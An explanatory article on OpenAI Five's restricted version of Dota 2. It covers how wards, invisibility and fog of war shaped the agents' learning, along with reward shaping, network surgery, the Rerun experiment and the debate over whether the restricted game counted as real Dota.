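# OpenAI Five's restricted version of Dota 2, and how human players exploit superhuman game agents

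## How Dota 2 works and how OpenAI's agents learned it

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a competitive video game that Valve released in 2013. OpenAI trained the networks by self-play, meaning that they played against current and earlier versions of themselves. In June 2018 the team began to beat amateurs at a restricted version of the game, which left out most of the characters and several mechanics (rules, items or abilities). In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, and later that month a few public players found ways to beat it.

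Two of the missing mechanics, wards and invisibility, affect what each side can know about the other. OpenAI restored both in July 2018, so the agents that lost to members of the public in 2019 had long been playing with them. It is hard to judge whether the early omission still mattered by then without some idea of how the game works.

### The game

Two teams of five play on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Each base has a large building called the Ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's. A typical game takes about 45 minutes.

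Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps set out from both bases at intervals, walk down the lanes and fight whatever they meet. Towers along each lane shoot at nearby enemies. In the simplified rules given in *Off The Beaten Lane* (Cook, Summerville and Colton, 2017), attackers have to destroy each lane's towers in order, starting with the outermost, and can't damage the Ancient until every tower in at least one lane has fallen. Fallen towers are therefore a good measure of which team is ahead. Cook and colleagues also describe strategies that avoid enemy heroes and target buildings. In split-pushing, for example, heroes attack buildings in several lanes at once and stay away from large fights.

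Backdoor protection limits what a lone hero can do this way. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*, a protected building currently takes less damage and heals itself while no enemy creep is near. A lone hero can still destroy a tower, but WIN.gg's *This is how and when to base race in Dota 2* says this is much harder than attacking alongside creeps. So players who want to attack a building usually wait for a wave of creeps or bring one along.

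Heroes grow stronger during the game. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns experience, which improves a hero's abilities, and gold, which buys items. Only the hero who strikes the final blow on a creep gets the gold for it. A courier, a unit that cannot fight, carries purchases from the shop so that the hero doesn't have to walk back for them. Some heroes are strongest early, while others must collect gold for a long time before they can contribute much, which is one reason a team might refuse to fight for the first twenty minutes.

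Besides the two teams, the map has neutral creatures, the strongest of which is Roshan. A team that kills Roshan gets an item that revives its carrier on the spot after death. The news site Inverse compared this to briefly having a sixth player.

Teams choose their heroes in a draft before the game begins. In professional play, the two captains take turns picking heroes for their own side and banning others from the match, and no hero can appear twice. The full game had 117 heroes in 2019, and OpenAI Five could play 17 of them.

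### What a team can and cannot see

Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, a Dota 2 team sees only the areas around its own heroes, creeps, buildings and wards. The fog of war covers everything else. Teammates share what they see. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Vision*, a hero on low ground cannot see up a cliff, trees block the view behind them, and most units see less far at night. Opposing heroes can therefore stand quite close together without knowing it.

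An observer ward is an item that a player plants on the map to give the whole team a view of the surrounding area. The supply is limited, and each ward expires after seven minutes in the version of the game that Cook and colleagues described, or six in the version covered by Hotspawn's *Ultimate Guide to Vision and Warding in Dota 2*. Opponents can see it only if they can detect invisible things, usually with a sentry ward, which reveals nearby invisible heroes and enemy wards. A sentry ward gives no view of the ground by itself, according to the game text in Dota Coach's *Sentry Ward*, so it works only where the team already has vision from another source.

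Invisibility is separate from fog. Certain abilities and items make a hero invisible, even to an enemy standing beside that hero in daylight.

Suppose two heroes are attacking a tower in the top lane, and three of their opponents have been out of sight for half a minute. The three may be killing creeps on the far side of the map, fighting Roshan, or coming through the trees to ambush the pair. Without more information, the careful choice is to leave the tower alone. An observer ward on the path the ambushers would have to take lets the pair see them coming. If three enemies appear there, the pair retreat, and their teammates may well attack in the bottom lane, where fewer defenders remain. If the path stays empty, the pair destroy the tower.

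An empty path does not prove that nobody passed. One of the three may have walked by while invisible, since an observer ward does not detect invisible heroes. Only a sentry ward beside it would have revealed that hero. The opponents may also find the observer ward with a sentry ward of their own and destroy it, though the pair would then at least learn that somebody had been there. Cook and colleagues report that professional teams also study where particular opponents like to place their wards.

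In *Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics*, Carvalho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recorded all 144 matches of The International 2025, the main annual tournament, from both teams' points of view and measured how often each player was visible to the other side. Winners and losers were about equally visible early on, but after roughly twenty minutes the winning teams were visible more often. They suggest that a team with a lead can afford to stand on contested ground while the other side hides. This is plausible, but the visibility data alone cannot separate cause from effect.

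### One early bot and two versions of OpenAI Five

The name OpenAI Five covers two different training efforts, and an older bot came before both of them.

The older bot played games with one hero on each side. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it produced its first results in March 2017 and beat leading professionals that August. It learned mostly by self-play, but staff also gave it a list of item sets to buy and trained one opening manoeuvre separately.

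OpenAI (2018) announced the five-hero system on 25 June 2018 and described the version from 6 June. That version played without wards or invisibility, and both sides used the same five heroes. It trained by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. It beat amateur teams and won some games against semi-professionals.

Five days after that announcement, OpenAI started a new training run, which lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. This run produced both the agents that lost to professionals at The International in August 2018 and the later versions that beat OG the following April. By the OG match, the run had included about 45,000 years of play, according to OpenAI (2019). Valve kept changing the game during the run, and OpenAI kept changing the network. To avoid restarting training after each change, OpenAI used a method it called surgery, which alters a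 network or its environment during training while keeping the skill already learned.

### What the agent received and what it decided

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's full technical account, mostly covers the ten-month training run. At each step, the agent from that run received about 16,000 numbers through a software interface to the game, rather than images of the screen. These numbers included positions, health, items, the time until an ability would be ready again, and the wards in view. The interface left out anything hidden by the fog. When an enemy hero dropped out of sight, the agent kept receiving the last values it had for that hero, along with the time since the hero was last visible. A human player could find the same information only by clicking around for it, while the agent had all of it at every step.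 OpenAI's practical reason for not using pixels was that drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing bill.

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. That comes to about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. For each decision, the agent chose an action, such as moving, attacking, casting a spell or planting a ward, and a target if the action needed one. It had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible choices, depending on the hero.

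An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into probabilities over its actions. Here the policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, most of them in an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM carries an internal state forward from one step to the next, so earlier events can influence what the network does now. This is close to indispensable in a game with fog, because the agent needs to remember that an enemy who walked into the trees ten seconds ago is still somewhere near them. The June 2018 system had 1,024 memory units for each hero. The ten-month run began with 2,048, and OpenAI doubled that to 4,096 on 26 August 2018, just after The International.

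Five copies of this network played together, each controlling one hero. They had the same parameters and almost the same input, plus a signal identifying the hero each controlled, and each kept its own memory. In the June 2018 version, the copies had no explicit communication channel. In the final version, they pooled part of their processed input, but their inputs were so nearly identical that they had little information to share.

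Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, chose which items a hero bought and in what order, which abilities it improved, which items it kept ready for use, and where the courier went. Scripts also bought wards, but the network decided when and where to place them. A separate program drafted the heroes. The network could estimate its chance of winning from the opening frames of a game, so OpenAI computed that estimate for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams from the 17 heroes. For each pick, the program chose the hero that led to the best estimated outcome, assuming the opponent replied with its best picks.

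### How it learned

Training started from random parameters, and in the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly. The agent did not learn by imitating recordings of human matches. Berner and colleagues mention using human data only to vary the items that heroes bought during training. The current agent played itself in 80 per cent of games and past versions in the rest.

OpenAI's agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward. Besides choosing actions, the network estimated how much reward was still to come. When an action turned out better than that estimate, training made it more likely in similar situations, and when it turned out worse, less likely. PPO also keeps each adjustment small, because the data come from a slightly older version of the network and a large change based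 on them can wreck what the agent already knows. Once the probability of an action has moved about 20 per cent from its value when the game was played, moving it further in the same direction brings no more benefit in that round of training.

A reward based only on winning or losing would have given the agent one signal for every 20,000 decisions. OpenAI used a shaped reward, which also gave points for intermediate events. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying an outer tower 2.25, and destroying a barracks (one of the base buildings that produce creeps) 6. Each unit of gold added 0.006, and the death of the agent's own hero subtracted 1. OpenAI then made three adjustments to this reward.

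The first made the game zero-sum: OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own, so that both sides could not profit from the same arrangement. The second shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. At thirty minutes a barracks was thus worth about 1.3 points and no longer 6, while the win kept its full 5. The last adjustment, "team spirit", decided how far heroes shared. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned by itself and ρ̄ is the average over the team, the hero received

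rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

and OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the run, by which point the five heroes split everything equally.

Rewards far in the future counted for less than immediate ones. Berner and colleagues express this discounting as a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. The horizon grew from one minute to fourteen during the run.

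The reward table had no entry for planting a ward or spotting an enemy, so vision increased the reward only when the team used it to gain gold, get kills, destroy buildings or win. It is hard to say how much the shaped reward affected the style of play. Berner and colleagues think it probably had some influence, but in a small test where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot, though much more slowly.

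At one stage, the team worried about the agents' tendency to gather all five heroes in a single lane and fight whoever came. This helped in the short run but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. OpenAI began randomly assigning heroes to lanes during training and penalising them for straying. A later comparison suggested that the penalty had made little difference.

### What "superhuman" means here

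OpenAI tracked progress without human opponents using TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo in chess that raises or lowers a player's rating based on its results. OpenAI set random play at 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points meant the stronger agent won roughly 80 per cent of games. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG reached 254.

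These TrueSkill ratings depend on the pool of 83 reference agents, most of which were earlier versions of OpenAI Five. They therefore measured how well an agent played against mostly related agents. An agent's rating could rise for months while it remained unable to counter a strategy that none of the reference agents had tried. Ratings also can't be compared between systems. The best one-on-one bot had a rating of 90, but it played a different game.

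Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five superhuman because of its results against people, especially its two straight wins over OG in a game with 17 heroes. They did not conclude that it was unbeatable. A single match of that kind, they write, "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players might come up with. Two days after the match, OpenAI still listed how far players could exploit the agent as an open question. To exploit an agent is to find a repeatable strategy that beats it far more often than the players' general strength would predict. OpenAI had reason to ask, because players had already found tricks that beat its older bot. In August 2017 Sumail, then the top one-on-one player, lost six games in a row to that bot and called it unbeatable. Six days later OpenAI published a list of the tricks, which visitors to that year's tournament had used.

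## Which parts of the game were removed, and how they were put back

The version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played in June 2018 lacked many parts of the full game. Both teams had to use the same five heroes, which players call a mirror match. Players could not place wards, fight Roshan or buy items that turn a hero invisible. There were no summoned creatures and no illusions, which are copies of a hero that look real to the other side. The rules also banned six other items and Scan, a team ability that shows whether an enemy hero is inside a chosen circle on the map. Unlike in the usual game, each hero had its own courier, which could not be killed, but players could not use couriers to scout or soak up damage.

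OpenAI lifted most of these restrictions over the following months. The first two columns of the table follow a list OpenAI published in July 2018, with the lifted restrictions crossed out. Dot Esports' *Top-ranked Dota 2 players demolished by AI* lists the same remaining restrictions for the benchmark match on 5 August. The last two columns come mainly from Berner and colleagues.

| | June 2018 | Benchmark, 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | Match against OG, 13 April 2019 |
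|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | Same five on both sides | Pool of 18, drafted | Pool of 18, line-ups set in advance | Pool of 17, drafted |
| Wards | Out | In | In | In |
| Roshan | Out | In | In | In |
| Invisibility items | Out | In | In | In |
| Boots of Travel, Quelling Blade, Tome of Knowledge, Infused Raindrop | Out | In | In | In |
| Bottle | Out | Out | Sources disagree | In |
| Divine Rapier | Out | Out | Out | In |
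| Summons and illusions | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Scan | Out | Out | Not stated | Not among the listed limits |
| Couriers | Five per team, invulnerable | Five per team, invulnerable | One per team, mortal | One per team, mortal |

The sources disagree about when a minor item, the Bottle, was allowed. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) lists the Bottle, which restores health, among the things newly allowed at The International. The change log published by Berner and colleagues shows the agent getting the Bottle only on 12 October, after the tournament, and the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon, on 28 November. The log is probably more reliable on what the agent could use, though its opponents may have had the Bottle earlier.

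### Why OpenAI left them out

When OpenAI announced the system in June, it said most of the restrictions were parts of the game "we haven't integrated yet". To integrate wards, for example, OpenAI had to write code that gave the network inputs describing the wards on the map, an action for placing one, and a way to choose the spot.

Berner and colleagues add that the team followed ordinary engineering practice, starting with something simple and adding complexity piece by piece, and did not choose the order of the mechanics as a course of lessons for the agent. The restrictions may still have made early learning easier.

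nadipity, an OpenAI team member who opened a Reddit Q&A in April 2019, wrote that the team first picked the heroes it thought would be easiest to learn, mostly ones that attacked from a distance and had straightforward abilities. The team later added heroes who fight at close range and more of those who usually support their teammates.

OpenAI gave two different reasons for removing summons and illusions. Berner and colleagues write that the team left out items that let a player control several units at once because supporting them would have added technical complexity. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that the professionals and former professionals who played the August benchmark learned that OpenAI thought illusions would be too hard on the humans, since the software might control several units with a precision no person could match.

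Both reasons could be true. But Merlini, one of the players, thought the ban had helped the agents because they never had to work out whether a hero was real or risk wasting spells on a copy. If he was right, removing illusions spared the agents a hidden-information problem as well as a control problem.

### The "real Dota" complaint

In response to the June results, Danny Paez wrote in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually* that the agents had been training on "easy mode". He pointed out that wards and Roshan are part of even average-level play, and compared the restricted game to tee-ball, a form of baseball in which small children hit a ball off a stand.

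The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan was more impressed, and gave the agents about an even chance of beating a professional team that August. But he thought it would be "ridiculous" to ask professionals to play without wards or Roshan. He expected software engineering to be the bottleneck, because the team would have two months to build both mechanics, train a new agent from scratch to use them, and probably fix a serious bug. He conceded that the schedule would be much easier to meet if OpenAI could adapt its existing agent.

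OpenAI had already acknowledged that wards and Roshan were "central components of professional-level play" and promised to add them as soon as possible. Less than four weeks after the June announcement, it reported that it had added both, restored invisibility and four of the six banned items, and replaced the mirror match with a pool of 18 heroes. It noted that many commenters had thought this would take another year. OpenAI also increased the agent's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to a human player's.

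These changes interact. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* explains that wards matter to the fight over Roshan because a team badly wants to know when its opponents are attacking him. Smerity's *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark* explains that Roshan lives in a pit with a single entrance, so a team attacked while fighting him can end up trapped between him and the enemy. Teams therefore go for Roshan when their opponents can't respond or don't know about it, and a ward at the entrance makes it much harder to fight him unnoticed.

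A hero can normally teleport only to friendly buildings, but Boots of Travel also let a hero teleport to creeps and teammates. Smerity gives the example of a team that is about to lose a big fight and uses the fight as a diversion while one hero teleports to a creep near the enemy base and attacks something important. This tactic is close to split-pushing, and neither side could do it with the boots until July.

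The larger hero pool also gave the agent many more situations to handle. There was one possible match-up in June, compared with about 11 million with 18 heroes, according to OpenAI. One of the added heroes, Riki, has an ability that makes him invisible, so opponents had to deal with invisibility even when nobody had bought an item for it.

To teach the agents to fight Roshan, OpenAI varied his health at random during training, anywhere from zero to the full amount. Berner and colleagues explain that agents early in training were too weak to beat him and learned to stay away, so they had no reason to try by the time they were strong enough to win. Varying his health made him very easy to kill in some games, where the agents could discover that it was worth doing.

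The agents were also not very good at some of the restored mechanics. PC Gamer reported that at the August benchmark they placed wards in awkward spots and did little to stop opponents who escaped by turning invisible.

### Five couriers, then one

After July, the couriers became the main complaint. In the normal game, five heroes share one courier, and the enemy can kill it. A hero who is badly hurt in an attack usually has to leave and recover. In the restricted version, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which could keep bringing healing items to the front so the hero could continue attacking. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agents' "signature high-pressure playstyle" to this. Opponents in self-play had the same couriers, so an agent that went home to heal presumably fell behind one that stayed.

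MoonMeander, one of the benchmark players, described being about to kill an enemy hero when the courier arrived with a healing item and the agent used it instantly. "No way a human could have done that," he told PC Gamer.

Many observers felt they were not watching "Real Dota", and OpenAI conceded again. According to Berner and colleagues, it changed to a single courier on 18 August, four days before the first match at The International and one day after moving the agent to a new version of the game. In the same revision, OpenAI deleted some inputs labelled "cheating" observations in the log, with no explanation of what they were.

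OpenAI Five lost both of its matches that week. OpenAI did not believe the courier change caused the losses, and thought the agent needed more training, bug fixes and less scripted logic. OpenAI may be right, but the agent had trained with one courier for less than a week, and OpenAI published no test that distinguished between the two explanations.

The change seems to have affected how the agents played, at least at first, though this is based on one observer's impression of one match. The writer gwern, who followed the first match on Reddit, passed on live comments by Michael Cook, co-author of *Off The Beaten Lane*. Cook thought the agents were less aggressive than before and noticed that they went for Roshan twice.

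By the following April the agent had had months to adjust, but in gwern's notes on the OG match, commentators still describe constant, intense pushing. One possible explanation is that the agent kept a habit the five couriers had first encouraged, because each new version started from the previous one. Another is that constant pushing may have been a good way to play with these 17 heroes, whatever the courier rules. Comparing an agent trained from the start with one courier to an agent trained from the start with five would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI did not report such an experiment.

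### How surgery works

In estimating two months, Irpan assumed that each new mechanic would require restarting training. OpenAI avoided this through surgery. Berner and colleagues report more than twenty successful surgeries over the ten months, along with many failures.

The easiest case is a new input. On 24 October 2018, for example, OpenAI gave the agent timers for the next appearance of neutral creatures and runes, which are power-ups that appear on the map. A layer of the network multiplies its list of inputs, x, by a grid of learned weights, W, and passes the result, y = Wx, to the layers after it. When x gets longer, W needs more columns. OpenAI filled the new columns with zeros:

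Ŵ = [W 0]

A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect. Before the operation, it might look like this:

```
W = [ 2.0  -1.0 ]     x = [ 1.0 ]     Wx = [ 1.5 ]
    [ 0.5   3.0 ]         [ 0.5 ]          [ 2.0 ]
```

Now add a timer as the third input, with a current reading of 0.8:

```
Ŵ = [ 2.0  -1.0  0 ]     x̂ = [ 1.0 ]     Ŵx̂ = [ 1.5 ]
    [ 0.5   3.0  0 ]         [ 0.5 ]           [ 2.0 ]
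                             [ 0.8 ]
```

The outputs are the same, so the later layers behave as before. With random weights of 0.9 and −1.2 in the new column, the outputs would have been 2.22 and 1.04. The later layers had not been trained on those values, so the agent would have played badly, and the large weight updates that followed could have destroyed skills it already had.

The zeros do not stay zero for long. In plain gradient descent, training changes each weight by the learning rate, times the error signal at the output, times the input, with the sign reversed. The current value of the weight doesn't enter into it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the error signals at the two outputs are −0.5 and 0.2. The new weights then become 0.04 and −0.016, and the timer begins to have a small influence on play. If it turns out to be useful, the influence grows. (OpenAI's optimiser, Adam,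 calculates the size of its steps differently, but it starts from the same products.)

Berner and colleagues state the general condition as

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

Here E is the code that turns the game state into input numbers, π is the policy, and the hats mark the new versions. In any given game state, the old and new agents must choose each action with the same probability.

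When OpenAI added units inside the network, it gave them random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. Each new unit computed something different, but none affected the next layer until training changed the outgoing weights. If the incoming weights had also been zero, the units would have been identical, and training could not have made them different.

This did not work for the LSTM, the network's memory, which OpenAI doubled in size in August 2018. An LSTM takes its own output as input at the next step, so its incoming and outgoing weights can't be cleanly separated. OpenAI instead used small random values, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating, so the new agent only approximately matched the old one.

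OpenAI reported that the first agents to learn warding used the same part of the network to decide where to walk and where to place wards, and that they often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking. The team suspected that movement was using most of that component's capacity, so it made two copies with identical parameters and let them diverge during training. A network diagram dated 6 August (OpenAI, 2018) shows separate outputs for the two decisions.

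These methods preserve what the agent does in a given situation, but not its results when the game changes, since a new item or action creates situations the agent has never met. Where possible, OpenAI tried to phase such changes in, starting with the new feature in 0 per cent of training games and gradually raising the share to 100. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly. Berner and colleagues learned the value of gradual changes from buyback, the option of paying gold to revive a dead hero at once. A script had controlled buyback, and the agent's overall play got worse when they abruptly gave it control instead. For new versions of Dota 2, an immediate switch usually worked well enough.

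A few practical problems remained:

- Adam keeps running averages from earlier training, and these no longer matched the new network. OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours, so that the averages could settle before any weights changed.
- The agent still played a fifth of its games against past versions of itself, so OpenAI had to convert all of those too. A faulty conversion would have left it with permanently weaker opponents.
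- Surgery could add inputs but not easily remove them. The network kept receiving some obsolete ones, which OpenAI fixed at constant values.

In nadipity's session, a team member recalled operations that produced no error message but left the agent behaving very strangely after the restart. In the weeks before the OG match, training became unstable and the team had to undo several recent changes.

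Surgery also means that the agent that beat OG was a direct descendant of one from the summer of 2018, though it is unclear exactly when training began. OpenAI wrote in August 2018 that the benchmark agent's parameters had been in training since 9 June, through six major revisions. Berner and colleagues put the start of the run at 30 June and describe their record as a simplified history. Their log has no entry between 30 June and 17 August, so it does not show when wards were added to training. If the August account is right, the agent probably spent its first weeks in a game without wards.

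### Training again from the start

After the public matches in April 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random parameters. It used the final network, rules and inputs from the beginning, except that the team banned the Divine Rapier because of a problem with the item. It also followed a simpler training schedule based on what the team had learned the first time.

Berner and colleagues report that Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, roughly a fifth of the 770 or so that the original agent had used by the time of the OG match. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

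This result gives reasons both for and against surgery. If the team had restarted training after each of its roughly twenty major changes, and each restart had taken as long as Rerun, the project would have lasted 40 months instead of ten. Rerun also depended on a finished environment and on settings the team had found during the original run. But Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the original agent had levelled off below what an agent trained from scratch could reach.

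Any of several differences between Rerun and the original might account for the gap between them. Rerun never played without wards or with five couriers. It was also trained without the doubling of the memory partway through and without the experiments with training settings. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning the restricted game first did lasting damage.

Rerun's 98 per cent win rate against the original OpenAI Five does not show that it was harder to exploit, because both agents were trained by self-play with the same methods. Members of the public had tried to find tricks that beat the original, but OpenAI reported no such test of Rerun.

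### What stayed out in 2019

Berner and colleagues list only two limitations that remained by the OG match. The agent could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the game left out four things that let a player control several units: the Illusion Rune, Manta Style, Helm of the Dominator and Necronomicon. There was one hero fewer than the previous summer because OpenAI dropped Lich after a new version of Dota 2 changed his abilities.

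Training had slowed very little when the pool grew from five heroes to 18, so after The International OpenAI spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, well short of professional level, and were not improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI had not had time to find out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that training might need better match-ups, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with those the agent had already mastered.

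A separate experiment used up to 80 heroes, but only for the early part of training. Berner and colleagues counted how many versions of the network each run needed to reach a given rating, then divided the count for the 17-hero run by the count for the larger pool. With 80 heroes the ratio was about 0.8, which they describe as training 20 per cent more slowly. They guess from this that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similar level to Rerun with about 20 per cent more training. A ratio of exactly 0.8 would mean 25 per cent more versions, or 10,000 where the smaller pool needed 8,000.

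That guess goes well beyond what the experiment tested. To compare the runs fairly, the team tested all of them in games with the same five heroes. The result shows that learning 80 heroes did not much slow the agent's learning of those five, but the test did not measure how well it played the rest. Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown might get worse later in training, and the trouble with 25 heroes gives some reason to expect that.

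Players were still arguing about whether this counted as Dota 2. In nadipity's session, one calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 teams of five, while 117 allow 167,549,733. By that measure OpenAI Five had mastered 0.0037 per cent of the game. The arithmetic is right, but it would be a fair measure of difficulty only if an agent had to learn each team separately. Answering a different player in the same session, a member of the OpenAI team wrote that in their trials with larger pools most heroes had become reasonably competent very quickly, which suggested that skills carried over between heroes. The team had not fully tested this, and another member called some of the evidence anecdotal.

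Leaving out heroes might also have protected the agent from particular strategies. A commenter in gwern's thread on the OG match argued that the usual answer to a team that groups up and attacks early is split-pushing with very mobile heroes, and that the 17-hero pool had none that made this possible. This slightly overstates the case, since the pool included Queen of Pain, who can teleport short distances, but a professional team choosing from all 117 heroes would have had many more options. gwern responded to the broader complaint that the method could never handle the full game by noting that the five-hero game had seemed just as far out of reach after the one-on-one results. OpenAI never tested whether the method could handle the full game, and it ended the competitive part of the project that April with no plans to add the remaining heroes.

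## Why leaving out wards and invisibility made learning easier

OpenAI left wards and invisibility out of the June 2018 game for engineering reasons, but this probably also made the game easier to learn. An agent with wards has to learn where to place them, even though the benefit may come minutes later and go first to a teammate. If opponents can turn invisible, an agent can't assume that an area is empty just because it sees no one there. OpenAI never measured how much easier the restricted game was, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

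### Acting on part of the picture

Dota 2 is a partially observed multi-agent game. At each step t the game has a true state s, which includes the position of every hero and ward. Player i receives only an observation o of that state, and the next state depends on the actions a of all ten players:

```
what player i sees:     o_t^i    =  O_i(s_t)
what player i does:     a_t^i    ~  π( · | o_1^i, ..., o_t^i )
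what happens next:      s_(t+1)  ~  P( · | s_t, a_t^1, ..., a_t^10 )
```

Here O is the rule for what the player can see, π is the player's policy, P is the rules of the game, and ~ means "drawn at random from".

In chess, O returns the whole board, so forgetting every earlier move would put a player at very little disadvantage. In Dota 2, very different states can produce the same observation. When three enemies are out of sight, the screen looks the same whether they are fighting Roshan or waiting in the nearest trees, and only earlier events can help a player judge which is more likely. Berner and colleagues therefore define the policy as a function of the whole history of observations, as in the second line above.

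By the end of a game, that history has about 20,000 entries. The network can't keep them all, so its LSTM has to carry a summary from step to step. A useful summary would include where each missing enemy was heading, what it was carrying, where the other team has placed wards, and how long ago Roshan died.

An ideal player would turn such a summary into probabilities. Take the earlier example of two heroes who are attacking a tower while three opponents are missing, and suppose they think there is a 40 per cent chance of an ambush. An observer ward covers the only path, and the path is empty. If nobody in the game can turn invisible, there is no ambush on the way. But if the opponents use invisibility in a fifth of their ambushes, the chance is

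(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.12

If they use it in half their ambushes, the same calculation gives 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show why invisibility complicates learning. The pair see the same empty path in each case, but what they should conclude depends on their opponents' habits, which change throughout training in self-play.

OpenAI's agents learned to go from observations to actions without explicitly calculating probabilities like these. Any inference took place inside the network. An example from OpenAI's June 2018 announcement suggests how much the network could infer. One hero, Sniper, can fire shrapnel over an area, which damages enemies inside it. Humans see these zones on the screen, but the agents' inputs at first left them out. The agents learned to walk out of a zone once their health started to fall, but they did not learn to avoid walking in. Anticipating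 an invisible hero is likewise harder than reacting to damage, although a player who remembers which enemy disappeared and when has some warning.

Training could improve the network's memory only to a limited extent. When OpenAI adjusted the network, it traced the effects of stored information across just 16 steps, or about two seconds of play. A fact stored in the LSTM ten seconds earlier could still affect an action, but training could not directly reward the network for storing it. Longer memories can develop anyway, because information worth keeping for two seconds may persist.

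Berner and colleagues examined what the LSTM's memory contained by training small additional networks to read predictions out of it, such as which enemy building a hero would soon help to destroy. They did not report a similar test for the positions of enemies in the fog, which would have shown how well the agents tracked those enemies.

### What the restricted game still hid

The fog of war stayed on in every version, so the agents that beat amateurs in June were already playing against enemies who could stay out of sight for a minute at a time. In the announcement that described the game without wards, OpenAI listed hidden information among the main difficulties of Dota 2.

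Removing invisibility clearly reduced the amount of hidden information. Removing wards increased it in one respect, because observer wards reveal parts of the map and both teams saw less without them.

Removing wards made it easier to judge how much the other team could see. Without them, a hero waiting in the trees can make a fair guess about whether anyone is watching, because the enemy's vision comes from buildings, which don't move, from creeps, which mostly follow the lanes, and from five heroes. Once the enemy has observer wards, any patch of forest might be watched, and the targets of an ambush may know about it before it begins. A team then has to consider what its opponents know, and whether to use sentry wards to find out.

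The restricted game also involved fewer decisions. Players didn't have to choose where to place wards, whether to look for enemy wards, or when to walk into danger to do either. This probably accounted for much of the simplification, since the agents had to deal with some hidden information anyway.

### How hidden units reached the network

OpenAI gave the agent some information that it would otherwise have had to remember. As the first section described, when an enemy hero disappears, the agent's input keeps the last values received for that hero, along with the time since the hero was last visible. Berner and colleagues list several other inputs of this kind, including the time since the agent last saw the enemy courier, whether Roshan was definitely alive or definitely dead, and the earliest and latest times at which he could return. For an item on the ground, the input could be "present",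 "not present" or "unknown".

OpenAI added some of these inputs late. Roshan's timing came on 3 October 2018, improved inputs for out-of-sight enemy heroes on 28 November, and information about lines of sight on 14 December. By then the agent had lost at The International and beaten one professional team in private, so none of these inputs was essential to strong play. They may still have replaced some work that the network had been doing badly.

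In the final version, the agent received information about wards through a list of units and a coarse map. The list held up to 189 units, with 60 places for wards, 30 for each side. Each ward had the same basic entries as any other unit, including its position and health. The map was ten tiles by ten and gave the number of allied and enemy wards in each tile, along with the fraction of the tile the agent's team could see. The network diagram OpenAI published in August 2018 already had map layers for vision and ward locations.

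According to Berner and colleagues, the agent's input kept the last known values of enemy heroes in the fog but included nothing about other units there. An enemy ward that a sentry ward had revealed would therefore drop out of the input as soon as the team lost sight of it. After that, the agent could account for the possibility that the enemy was watching only if its LSTM retained information about the ward.

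OpenAI's developers said in nadipity's Q&A that the agents could not see through the fog of war. But the "cheating" observations that OpenAI removed on 18 August 2018, along with the extra couriers, remain unexplained. In another appendix, Berner and colleagues use "cheating" to mean observing anything a human player could not see. They write that the game's interface prevented this, then refer to a further appendix for what sounds like an exception, but that appendix describes only three other incidents. OpenAI's post about The International, published five days after the change, explains the new courier rule but doesn't mention the observations.

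Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these documents what the inputs were. They may have revealed something in the fog or concerned the couriers, which changed on the same day. If they revealed hidden units, the agent at the August benchmark had an easier problem than its human opponents.

### Finding a use for a ward

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a useful action before it can learn to repeat it. It can easily try placing a ward, but finding a good place for one is much harder.

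In the two games against OG, each hero had about eight types of action available at a time. If a hero who had just received a ward picked among eight types at random, 7.5 times a second, it would plant the ward after about one second on average, probably wherever the courier delivered it. To carry the ward for thirty seconds, long enough to reach somewhere useful, the hero would have to choose something else 225 times in a row, which has a probability of (7/8)²²⁵, or less than one in a trillion.

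When OpenAI added wards, it used a technique called surgery to keep the agent's existing skills, so the agent did not start from random behaviour. It already moved around the map with a purpose and would sometimes have passed good spots for a ward. But it had no experience of using wards, and most of its early attempts probably achieved nothing.
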